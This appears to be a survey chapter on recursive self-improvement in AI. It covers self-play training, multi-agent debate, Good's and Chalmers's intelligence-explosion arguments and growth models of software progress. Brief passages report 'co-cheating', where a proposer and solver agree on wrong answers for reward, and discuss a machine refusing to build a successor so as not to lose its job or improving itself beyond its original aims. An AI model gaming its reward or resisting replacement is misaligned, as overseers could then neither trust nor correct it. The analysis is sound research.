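*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one model in turn, with no outside check on the answers. One copy, the questioner, writes maths questions, and the other, the solver, answers each one several times. Since nobody knows the right answers, the solver's most common answer counts as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match the most common one, which is meant to indicate a suitably hard question. After three rounds, the average score of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on general reasoning had risen by 3.81 points.

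Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran a smaller Qwen model for ten rounds. Its average score on seven maths tests started at 46.17, peaked at 49.10 in round three, and fell to 34.60 by round ten.

The main cause was questions with missing or contradictory conditions. These divide the solver's answers just as good hard questions do, so the method rewards the questioner for writing more of them. Li and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check samples of the questions. The share that were valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. A filter that kept only questions with middling agreement among the solver's answers made matters worse, as only 27.6% of the questions it kept were valid. The questioner also repeated itself. Three types of question made up 59.5% of the round-five sample, often with new wording or numbers that got past the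 rule against repetition. By round ten, even on valid questions, the solver's most common answer was correct only 2% of the time.

To test whether the bad questions caused the decline, Li and colleagues trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The solver trained on the repaired set finished at 49.91 and the other at 46.54. The invalid questions account for part of the decline, but they can't explain a fall to 34.60 by themselves.

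Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, and uses a frozen copy of the original model to spot repeated ones. It reached 51.92 in round ten and beat R-Zero's best score in every round. It is not quite a closed loop, because GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples used in that initial training, and the researchers mixed some of them back in each round. These examples serve much the same purpose as the 10% of real text in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. But the initial training alone raised the score only to 47.07, so most of the gain came from self-play.

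Other systems from 2026 mostly level off too. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) tested a baseline whose majority-vote accuracy fell from 83% to 65% in five rounds. The paper's improved method, which directs practice towards diagnosed mistakes, peaked in round five and then slipped. In *AERO* (2026), majority-vote accuracy fell to 35% by the final round, partly because the questions got harder. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, made most of its gains in the first 50 or so training steps. *False Frontiers* (2026) found that a proposer and a solver can come to agree on wrong answers and earn rewards for it, which the paper calls "co-cheating".

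*MM-Zero* (2026) is an exception so far. Its model's score on visual maths problems rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five, with no sign of levelling off. Five rounds may be too few to tell, since R-Zero also seemed to be working after the three rounds its paper reported.

A systematic study cited in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reached a conclusion that fits most of these cases. Self-play lasts only if there is a control on what enters the training data and a reward tied to reality, and it collapses by default when either fails. Absolute Zero uses Python for both. R-Zero's filter let in the wrong questions, and its reward measured agreement among the model's answers. These experiments used small models, so the scores at which they levelled off are weak evidence about the limits of the strongest systems. But a larger model that trains on its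 own majority votes could still reinforce its mistakes.

### Debate without training

Programs might also help each other within a single conversation, without any change to their weights. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. One example asked for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy got the number of rubies wrong and answered 225, while the other correctly answered 595. After reading the other's answer, the first copy changed its total to 560, and a round later to 595.

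Debate among three copies of ChatGPT over two rounds did better than a single copy or a majority vote among separate answers. On arithmetic, the single copy was right 67% of the time, the majority vote 69%, and debate 82%. On school maths problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. In some cases every copy started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer, which a vote on the original answers could not have done.

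Later tests were less favourable to debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with simple voting, using five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. With a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. On arithmetic, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time, while the most common form of debate scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after five. The two papers used different models and numbers of copies, which may explain some of the disagreement.

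Choi and colleagues explain their result with a simple model. Each copy has a number of points for each possible answer and adds a point for every copy it sees choosing that answer. Suppose every copy starts with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that it chooses correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, of which three are right on average, and its expected share becomes

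$$\frac{3+3}{5+5} = 0.6$$

Some debates drift towards the truth and others away from it, with no change on average. Mathematicians call a process like this, whose expected next value equals its current one, a martingale.

Voting amplifies the copies' existing tendency to be right or wrong. If there are two possible answers and five independent copies are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Debate can weaken this effect by making the copies' errors less independent. R-Zero's trouble also comes from voting, since it trained its solver on the majority's answer even when that answer was wrong.

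The theorem is weak evidence against debate, because it assumes that the copies count answers and ignore reasons, and giving reasons is the point of debating. The measurements are more persuasive. Choi and colleagues found that the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as it would if the reasons made little difference. There were exceptions, including on medical questions, where copies assigned different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, scored up to 84% in debate and 82% in a vote.

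In a further test, Choi and colleagues stopped any copy that had found the right answer from changing it. The Qwen model's average after five rounds of debate rose from 71% to 83%, well above the vote. This method requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used on real questions, but a proof checker or a program's tests could identify right answers where such checks exist. When the researchers treated the majority's answer as the right one, debate improved to around 75%, still slightly below the vote.

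Researchers have since tried to build on voting. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) accepts that a vote can match a full debate, and describes a method that shows each copy the previous round's majority answer before it replies. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) examines whether debate works better when the copies start from more varied answers and consider one another's confidence.

### When an exchange raises ability

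Distillation from a stronger model doesn't need a checker. Two copies of the same model, however, can improve each other only if an external checker can more reliably identify which attempts worked than they can. Agreement between the copies is a poor substitute. It can bring out knowledge that most of their answers already reflect, which is probably why R-Zero improved at first, but it can't correct a mistake they share.

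Even a perfect checker is useful only for problems that the copies solve some of the time. The problems have to become harder as the copies improve, while staying varied and well posed. Someone also has to keep the results, in the weights or in a saved memory.

Conversation contributes little to the clearest successes. In Absolute Zero, the proposer supplies a puzzle, the solver supplies an answer, and Python checks it within moments, without any discussion between them. This works well for programming, mathematics and games, where a machine can check an answer easily. Such checks are much harder to arrange for the design of a new AI system, because the most direct way to find out whether the system is better is to train and test it.

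## The argument that a machine could design a better machine

People design better AI systems by training and testing many of them, even without an easy way to check each idea. If a machine did this work better than people do, it could presumably build a better machine than they can, and the new machine might then do the same. The best-known version of this argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War.

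### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later writers often omit.

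Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a 1951 prediction by Turing that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and dates Good's first account of an intelligence explosion to 1959. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might get there, starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They would spend many times as much on one equal to a human baby, then a small percentage more to reach "the baby Newton". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant progress far faster than any science had ever made, but not infinitely fast.

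In 1965 Good also responded to B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but guessed that an ultraintelligent one would cost only twice as much. The guess assumes that machine intelligence doesn't become much harder to increase just above the human level, and Good offered little evidence for that assumption.

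Good's dates were wrong. The 1962 article guessed 1978, and the 1965 one thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. But the argument itself contains no date. It can be written as four premises:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses them at intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. The better machine can design one better than itself, and so can each of its successors.
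4. Nothing stops the sequence early.

If all four premises are true, machines should end up far more capable than people. Only the premise about design looks true by definition, while the other three are claims about the world. Good barely mentioned the last premise and moved straight from what the machines "could" do to what "would" happen.

### Von Neumann's threshold

An older reason to doubt that a machine can build a better machine is that a maker seems to need to be more complicated than what it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed this in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts it cuts. A machine that builds another machine apparently has to contain a full description of it, plus instructions for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet living things reproduce,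 and very simple organisms have evolved into complicated ones.

Von Neumann imagined an automaton floating among loose parts, such as girders, switches and artificial muscles. It reads a description coded on a long chain and assembles whatever the chain describes, and another device copies the chain. If the chain describes the whole automaton, the automaton can build a second one and give it the copied chain, so that the second can do the same. The chain doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the automaton uses it both as instructions and as something to copy. If the description includes extra parts, the automaton will build something more complicated than itself.

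Von Neumann concluded that automata below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler ones, while those above it can build others at least as complex as themselves, and the process can become explosive. He guessed that the critical number of parts was in the millions but had no good estimate. A later mathematical treatment, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, proves that such a threshold exists and that in most cases offspring rank below their parents in their capacity to produce further offspring.

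This refutes the objection that a maker must always be more complicated than its product, but it adds little support to Good's argument. Greater complexity doesn't necessarily make a machine more capable, since bolting useless girders onto it would also make it more complicated. The automaton also builds only what the chain describes, so it needs a better description to build a better machine. In nature, mutation and selection produce better descriptions, but Good's argument requires the machine to produce them through its own ability as a designer.

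### Chalmers's condition

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gave the argument a more careful form. Chalmers, a philosopher, complained that academics had mostly ignored the idea of a singularity, a common name for an intelligence explosion. The article defines AI as artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, AI+ as intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and AI++ as intelligence at least as far beyond that person's as that person's is beyond a mouse's. Chalmers argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless a "defeater" such as a war or a deliberate halt intervenes.

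Most of the argument's weight rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people have intelligence $I_0$ and build a machine $r$ times as intelligent, that machine can build another at least $r$ times as intelligent as itself, and so on. After $n$ generations,

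$$I_n \ge r^n I_0$$

Chalmers suggests, as an example, that AI++ might require a hundred times human intelligence. Reaching that level would take $\log 100/\log r$ generations, where $r$ is the ratio of each machine's intelligence to its designer's. That comes to 49 generations if each machine is 10% better than its designer and 463 if each is 1% better. The thesis therefore has to hold for only a limited number of generations, and for only one type of system that people can build.

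### Machines that surpass people

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. First, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Second, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. A sceptic can reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat, or that part of how the brain works is not mechanical. Chalmers finds these replies possible but not very plausible. The argument concerns only what the machine can do, so it is not affected by the well-known objection that a simulated brain would not really understand anything.

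Whether human-level AI leads to something better depends on how people build it. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process so that it produces geniuses. Copying a brain more exactly has the same limitation. Machine learning, the method behind today's language models, is different because developers can usually improve the training algorithm or run it for longer.

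Another objection is that "more intelligent" may not have a definite meaning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that forecasts of an explosion sometimes assume every intelligent being can be ranked on a single scale. The paper questions this assumption because a very capable AI system may fail at obvious tasks, and a high score on one kind of test shows little about other abilities. François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing reasoning tests, takes a related view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a given range of tasks, so two systems can't be compared until that range is stated. If both start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled at tasks nobody told it about in advance.

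Chalmers replies that the argument can be made without appealing to intelligence. It requires only some ability $G$ that helps a system build other systems with more of $G$. Programming might be such an ability. A machine that had practised programming on a vast scale might not count as very intelligent by Chollet's definition, but it could still write a program that is better at programming than it is.

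This reply rescues the argument but narrows its conclusion. If $G$ is programming, the conclusion is only that programming ability will explode. Whether other abilities rise with it, such as the ability to do science, wage war or make people happy, depends on how closely they are connected to programming in machines, and the connections found in people may not carry over. Chalmers notes that an indirect connection would be enough, because a machine that is superb at design but poor at biology could still build another that is good at biology. But this assumes that the designer can tell good biology from bad, or has access to something that can. Researchers therefore have to test each ability separately to find out whether a machine surpasses people at it.

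### Design as intellectual work

If "designing" a machine means only drawing up plans for it, the premise that design is intellectual work is true by definition. But testing a plan for an AI system takes chips, electricity and time as well as thought.

Chollet makes a broader version of this point in AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. He argues that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together, so it makes no sense to expect explosive results from improving the brain alone. Many people may be as gifted as Einstein but achieve nothing comparable because they never meet the right problem at the right time. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he compares a self-improving system to a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it moves. The device still reaches a top speed in air because drag rises too, and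 without air some other limit takes over.

A thought experiment shows how much this matters. Imagine a laboratory whose staff suddenly think and type a hundred times faster, while their experiments take as long as before. A project used to take 100 days, of which 50 went on thinking and 50 on waiting for results. It now takes 50.5 days, so the laboratory is only about twice as fast. If waiting took up a share $w$ of the original time, the speed-up is

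$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/100}$$

If the laboratory spends only a tenth of its time waiting, it becomes about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast staff could not make it more than ten times as fast.

However, the staff could use the 50-day wait to think, and each would have the equivalent of more than 13 years to do so. They might find smaller experiments that answer the same question, or work out in advance which ones would fail. If this halved the waiting, the project would take 25.5 days. The calculation therefore sets a limit on what faster staff can do with the old methods, but it can't be used to work out how much waiting better methods would save.

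Waiting is more damaging to the most extreme forecasts. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later marked it obsolete, in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own time. Once AI systems do the designing, the first doubling takes two calendar years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

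$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \cdots = 4$$

years, by which time speed would be infinite. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics forbid this. A fixed delay forbids it much sooner. If making and testing each generation of chips takes six months however fast the designers think, there can never be more than two doublings a year. But ten doublings would still take only about nine years and make the computers 1,024 times as fast. The delay rules out infinite speed in four years without ruling out something most people would call an explosion.

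Chollet's objection is therefore strong against the idea that an isolated program could make itself more intelligent just by thinking. It is weaker against a system with many chips and a steady supply of problems, because such a system can work on its surroundings as well as on itself. Good seems to have had something like this in mind, since he expected a machine to improve itself "by acquiring new equipment".

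### Whether each machine can do it again

The first step, in which a machine designs a better machine, looks almost like a matter of logic. People designed the first machine, so the best machine they can design is at least as good as that one. The first machine is better at design than people, so it can design something better still. This holds only if being better at design means producing better designs, rather than the same designs faster and more cheaply. A better design must also be possible. In 1962, Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of possible intelligence.

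Further repetitions raise a harder problem. The computer scientist Toby Walsh has objected that a machine could go on improving forever without getting very far. Suppose the first successor gains one unit of ability, the next gains half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. After $n$ generations the total gain is

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots+\tfrac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} = 2-\tfrac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

which never reaches 2. Yudkowsky's essay used the same kind of sum to get endless progress in a limited time, because there the waits halved. Here the gains halve, and endless time brings limited progress.

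Every machine in Walsh's sequence designs a better one and nothing stops them, so all of Good's premises can be true while his conclusion is false. Good's argument works only with something like Chalmers's minimum proportion. Chalmers discusses a similar case, in which the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. However long that sequence runs, the last machine is never more than about 21% better than the original designers. With a constant gain of 10%, a long enough sequence could produce a machine more than a hundred times as good as they are.

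One limit on what the example of the halving designer proves is the size of a unit of ability. If each unit means ten times as many problems solved in a day, two units mean a hundred times as many, and a sequence that "never passes 2" ends very close to Chalmers's example of superintelligence. Chess ratings work this way. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a program whose rating rises steadily is multiplying its odds against any fixed opponent. Chalmers concedes that taking the logarithm of almost any growing quantity can make its growth look modest, and asks only for a measure that fits people's ordinary sense of intelligence. That requirement is vaguer than it sounds, because the ordinary sense comes from comparing people with one another.

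Diminishing returns don't necessarily limit the total improvement, which also depends on how fast the gains shrink. If the second gain is half the first, the third gain is a third of the first, and so on, the total grows without limit, but very slowly. It passes five times the first gain after 83 generations and ten times only after 12,367.

There is decent evidence that human research has diminishing returns. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, causing a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and many fields need more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. Sustained acceleration is also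 rare, so anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence. But Thorstad is arguing against a stronger claim than Chalmers needs. Someone could reject the discontinuity and still expect machines to move far beyond people over several decades.

Chollet tests the argument against science, which already improves itself because discoveries lead to computers and networks that help scientists make more discoveries. On the AI Podcast, he describes a study in which experts rated the importance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. The ratings stayed roughly flat, although the number of scientists had grown exponentially. He infers that science uses exponentially more resources to make steady progress, and that a self-improving AI would do the same. He calls this an intuition, not a proof.

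The comparison is useful but incomplete. Expert ratings are a crude measure of output. More importantly, scientists in 1950 and 2000 had much the same brains, while the problems got harder. In Good's sequence the researchers also improve, and a good artificial researcher, unlike a human one, can be copied thousands of times. The outcome depends on whether the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder.

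Chalmers suspects that small differences in design ability might lead to large differences in what gets designed. He gives the example of Turing and an average person, whose small difference in ability seems to have separated inventing the computer from inventing nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one success chosen in hindsight and doesn't show that a machine slightly better than Turing would find the next step equally easy. The proportionality thesis is a claim about rates of return, so only measuring those rates can settle it.

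### One designer or a whole economy

In his definition, Good compares the machine with one person at a time ("any man however clever"). But no single person can design and make a modern computer, which takes chip designers, toolmakers, chemists, mines, power stations and paying customers. A machine could outdo each person involved and still do worse than all of them together.

The economist Robin Hanson pressed this kind of objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on a blog they both wrote for. The exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" means the sudden take-off of a single AI. Yudkowsky thought one project might find a way for its AI to rewrite its own design and would then quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought progress comes from many small improvements that spread through trade and imitation, so no project would get so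 far ahead. He agreed that growth could become much faster, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together, as it had after the arrival of farming and of industry.

One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart had the staff use their own tools to build better tools, which is close to what Good described. The laboratory did excellent work but did not outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the feedback loop was incomplete, because better tools did not change the brains of the people using them. An AI that improved the part of itself that does the designing would complete the loop. He also pointed to human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans have built cities and rockets.

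Hanson's side can answer that a human raised alone would not build a rocket either. Most of what separates the two species today is knowledge that people accumulated and passed on over thousands of years, which looks more like an economy than a single mind. But people could accumulate it only because their brains allowed it, so the example partly supports both sides.

Language models also offer some support for each side. They learned from text written by a vast number of people, and they run on chips that depend on a worldwide industry, much as Hanson would have expected. But one general training method has produced ability across many fields, without hand-built parts for each, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

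Copying also weakens the objection from Good's wording. If a machine matches the best individual at every job in the chain, its owner can run thousands of copies and give them different jobs, though the copies would still need factories. Good expected machines to link up so closely that it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several, and he thought this would give them an advantage over human committees, which have to rely on speech. In the experiments on teams of agents, several teams did worse than a single agent, which suggests that the advantage isn't automatic.

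Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* narrows the dispute to a question about growth rates when a system reinvests its cognitive work in improving its own cognition. The paper ends by calling this an open problem, which seems a fairer description than Good's "unquestionably".

### What could stop the sequence

Even if each machine could build a better one, it might not do so. Chalmers divides the possible reasons into lack of motivation and unfavourable circumstances, such as a war, an accident or a shortage of some resource. Most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of something, such as energy. Chalmers thinks the foreseeable supply of energy would last for many generations of machines. He may be right, but a particular laboratory might not be able to buy the energy it needs.

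Chalmers considers motivation the more likely obstacle. People might decide that an intelligence explosion would be bad and forbid the research. When Chalmers raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not forbid it, because stopping would make it more likely that a foreign power succeeded first. This is a prediction about governments, which definitions and measurements of returns cannot settle.

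A machine might also refuse to design a better one. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job, and answers that the machine could instead improve itself gradually, "out of all recognition". Chalmers observes that a single advanced system that placed great value on building better ones might be enough to restart the process, at least if it came first. Systems that came before it might be able to prevent this.

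A machine might also refuse because it expects its successor to pursue different aims from its own, which would be a better reason than unemployment. Good's remedy would not obviously help with that, because a machine that has improved itself beyond recognition may not have kept its aims either.

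## Whether the gains would speed up or run down

If machines do all the work of improving AI, as Good imagined, progress speeds up when they improve faster than new ideas get harder to find, and slows down when they don't. Economists who study research model this with an equation in which the outcome depends on the ratio of two numbers.

### A model of software progress

Let $S$ be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips. If a new training method produces an equally good model with half the compute, $S$ doubles. Let $E$ be the effort that goes into research. Then

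$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,S\,E^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and $c$ sets the units. The first $S$ on the right means that software would improve by the same percentage every year if nothing else changed.

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. With $\lambda = 0.6$, ten times the effort produces about four times the progress. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With $\beta = 0.5$, software that is four times as good improves at half the percentage rate for the same effort.

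When people do the research, $E$ depends on hiring. When AI does it on fixed hardware, software that is twice as good can run twice as many researchers on the same chips, so $E$ rises in proportion to $S$. Replacing $E$ with $S$ gives

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,S^{\,1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of $S$ then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

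If $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, then $r = 1.2$ and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the eleventh takes three, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years, 15 times as long as the first doubling. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and the same $\beta$, $r$ is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so if the first again takes six months, the eleventh takes a year.

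No real system could complete the first series. After 200 doublings, each new one would take about 15 seconds, and the same chips would be doing $10^{60}$ times as much useful work as at the start. Chips perform a limited number of operations per second and every task needs at least a few, so there is a limit to how efficient software can be, although nobody knows what it is. An $r$ above 1 therefore implies that progress would accelerate for a while, but that the acceleration would end before software reached this limit. How far it goes depends on how much today's software can still improve.

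Even with an $r$ below 1, software could improve fast enough that someone living through it might call it an explosion. Ten doublings make software 1,024 times as good. If the first doubling takes six months, all ten take 3.7 years when $r$ is 1.2 and 7 years when it is 0.8.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate $r$ from the years in which people did the research. If effort grew at a steady rate $g_E$ and software at a steady rate $g_S$, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That means $\lambda g_E = \beta g_S$, and therefore

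$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_S}{g_E}$$

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate $r$, by counting how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research inputs. If each year a company doubled its research inputs and its algorithms became 2.3 times as efficient, its $r$ would be 1.2, because a 2.3-fold gain is 1.2 doublings.

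Estimates of software growth vary a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a much lower figure, based on training small models. Patel and Han combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or slightly less than one doubling a year. For the same growth in inputs, the first estimate implies an $r$ almost three times as high as the second.

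The lower figure is probably too low for a leading company. Patel and Han's models used at most $10^{19}$ operations. A leading model uses roughly a million times as many or more, and some methods help only at that scale. The experiment also covered only pretraining, the first stage of training.

Estimates from large models can be too high for a related reason. Davidson gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A company that discovers the method and then trains much larger models will credit it with the fourfold gain, though part of that gain came from the extra compute. In an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, there would be little extra compute, so the measured $r$ would be too high.

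The remedy is to run the new algorithms at the old scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, this lowers a year's gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the real correction would be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time. But a correction as large as the one in the example would reduce $r$ by a quarter, from 1.2 to 0.9, and change the forecast from speeding up to slowing down. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures needed to resolve this.

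Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also from Forethought, simulates the loop with compute held fixed. Its range for $r$ is 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, which covers both cases above. Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60% likely that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

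### People and chips as bottlenecks

In the model, AI supplies all of the research effort. If people still do part of the work, their part limits how much the whole can speed up, much as waiting for experiments limited the laboratory whose staff thought a hundred times faster. Amdahl's law, from computing, gives the limit. If 90% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes $1/(0.1 + 0.9/10)$, or 5.3, times as fast, and speeding up that 90% further can never make the whole more than ten times as fast. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

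The maximum speedup rises as AI takes over more kinds of work. If people do only 5% of the original work instead of 10%, it rises from 10 times to 20 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model in which better technology has two effects. A 1% rise in the level of technology increases the research that each unit of compute can do by $\eta$%, and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by $\mu$%. Making AI cheaper to run has only the first effect, so the human share of tasks eventually limits the gains. Sustained acceleration also needs AI that can do new kinds of research. A company could therefore report large efficiency gains every year while the same few human decisions still held back its research.

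Compute is harder to get around, because researchers have to test their ideas. To study this, economists use a production function, a formula for how much output comes from given inputs. Let $L$ be research labour, human or artificial, and $K$ the compute available for experiments. If the two are equally important, effort is

$$E = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

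The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, effort depends entirely on the scarcer input. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $E = \sqrt{LK}$. The table shows how effort changes when labour increases and compute stays at its starting level.

| $\sigma$ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Unlimited labour |
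|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 times the effort | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 5.33 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No limit |

At $\sigma = 0.5$ the formula is Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up. At any $\sigma$ below 1, effort eventually stops rising while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress on fixed compute must slow down whatever $r$ is. With $\beta = 0.5$, software eventually grows with the square of time, which is far slower than doubling at regular intervals. But at $\sigma = 0.8$, where the ceiling is 16, progress could accelerate a great deal before it slows.

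Fixed compute weakens the loop even when $\sigma$ is 1, because effort then rises only with the square root of $S$, which halves the effective value of $\lambda$. So if $r$ was estimated from years when labour and compute grew together, it would have to exceed 2, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate once compute stopped growing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimates of $\sigma$ for leading AI research. In their baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes, and an explosion was plausible. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, $\sigma$ came out near zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. They had limited data on research compute and wages, and hope to run randomised trials. The two estimates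 are too far apart to support either side, but they show that the disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones.

Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments and training runs need. If a fixed set of chips can run twice as many experiments each time software doubles, then $K$ in the formula rises along with $L$, effort rises in proportion to $S$ again, and $\sigma$ stops mattering. This works well if a small model is a good guide to a large one, but badly for a method like the one in Davidson's example, which looks nearly useless at $10^{20}$ operations. A laboratory has to do something close to its largest training run to discover that method's value, and it has enough chips for only a few of those, however efficient its software becomes.

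*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible shortages, including compute for running the artificial researchers, compute for training the final model, and data. Data may matter most if better text collections produced most of the past gains, as in Patel and Han's experiment, because a company can gain only so much by repeatedly filtering the same internet. Patel and Han have no particular reason to think the gains are about to stop. They cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could improve data by testing one collection against another, although each test uses compute.

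### The fall in pretraining loss

For years, outsiders had to infer software progress from public benchmarks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own record of pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI measured the loss before the later stages of training, on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing among 2.1.

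In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow, would have suggested a slowdown.

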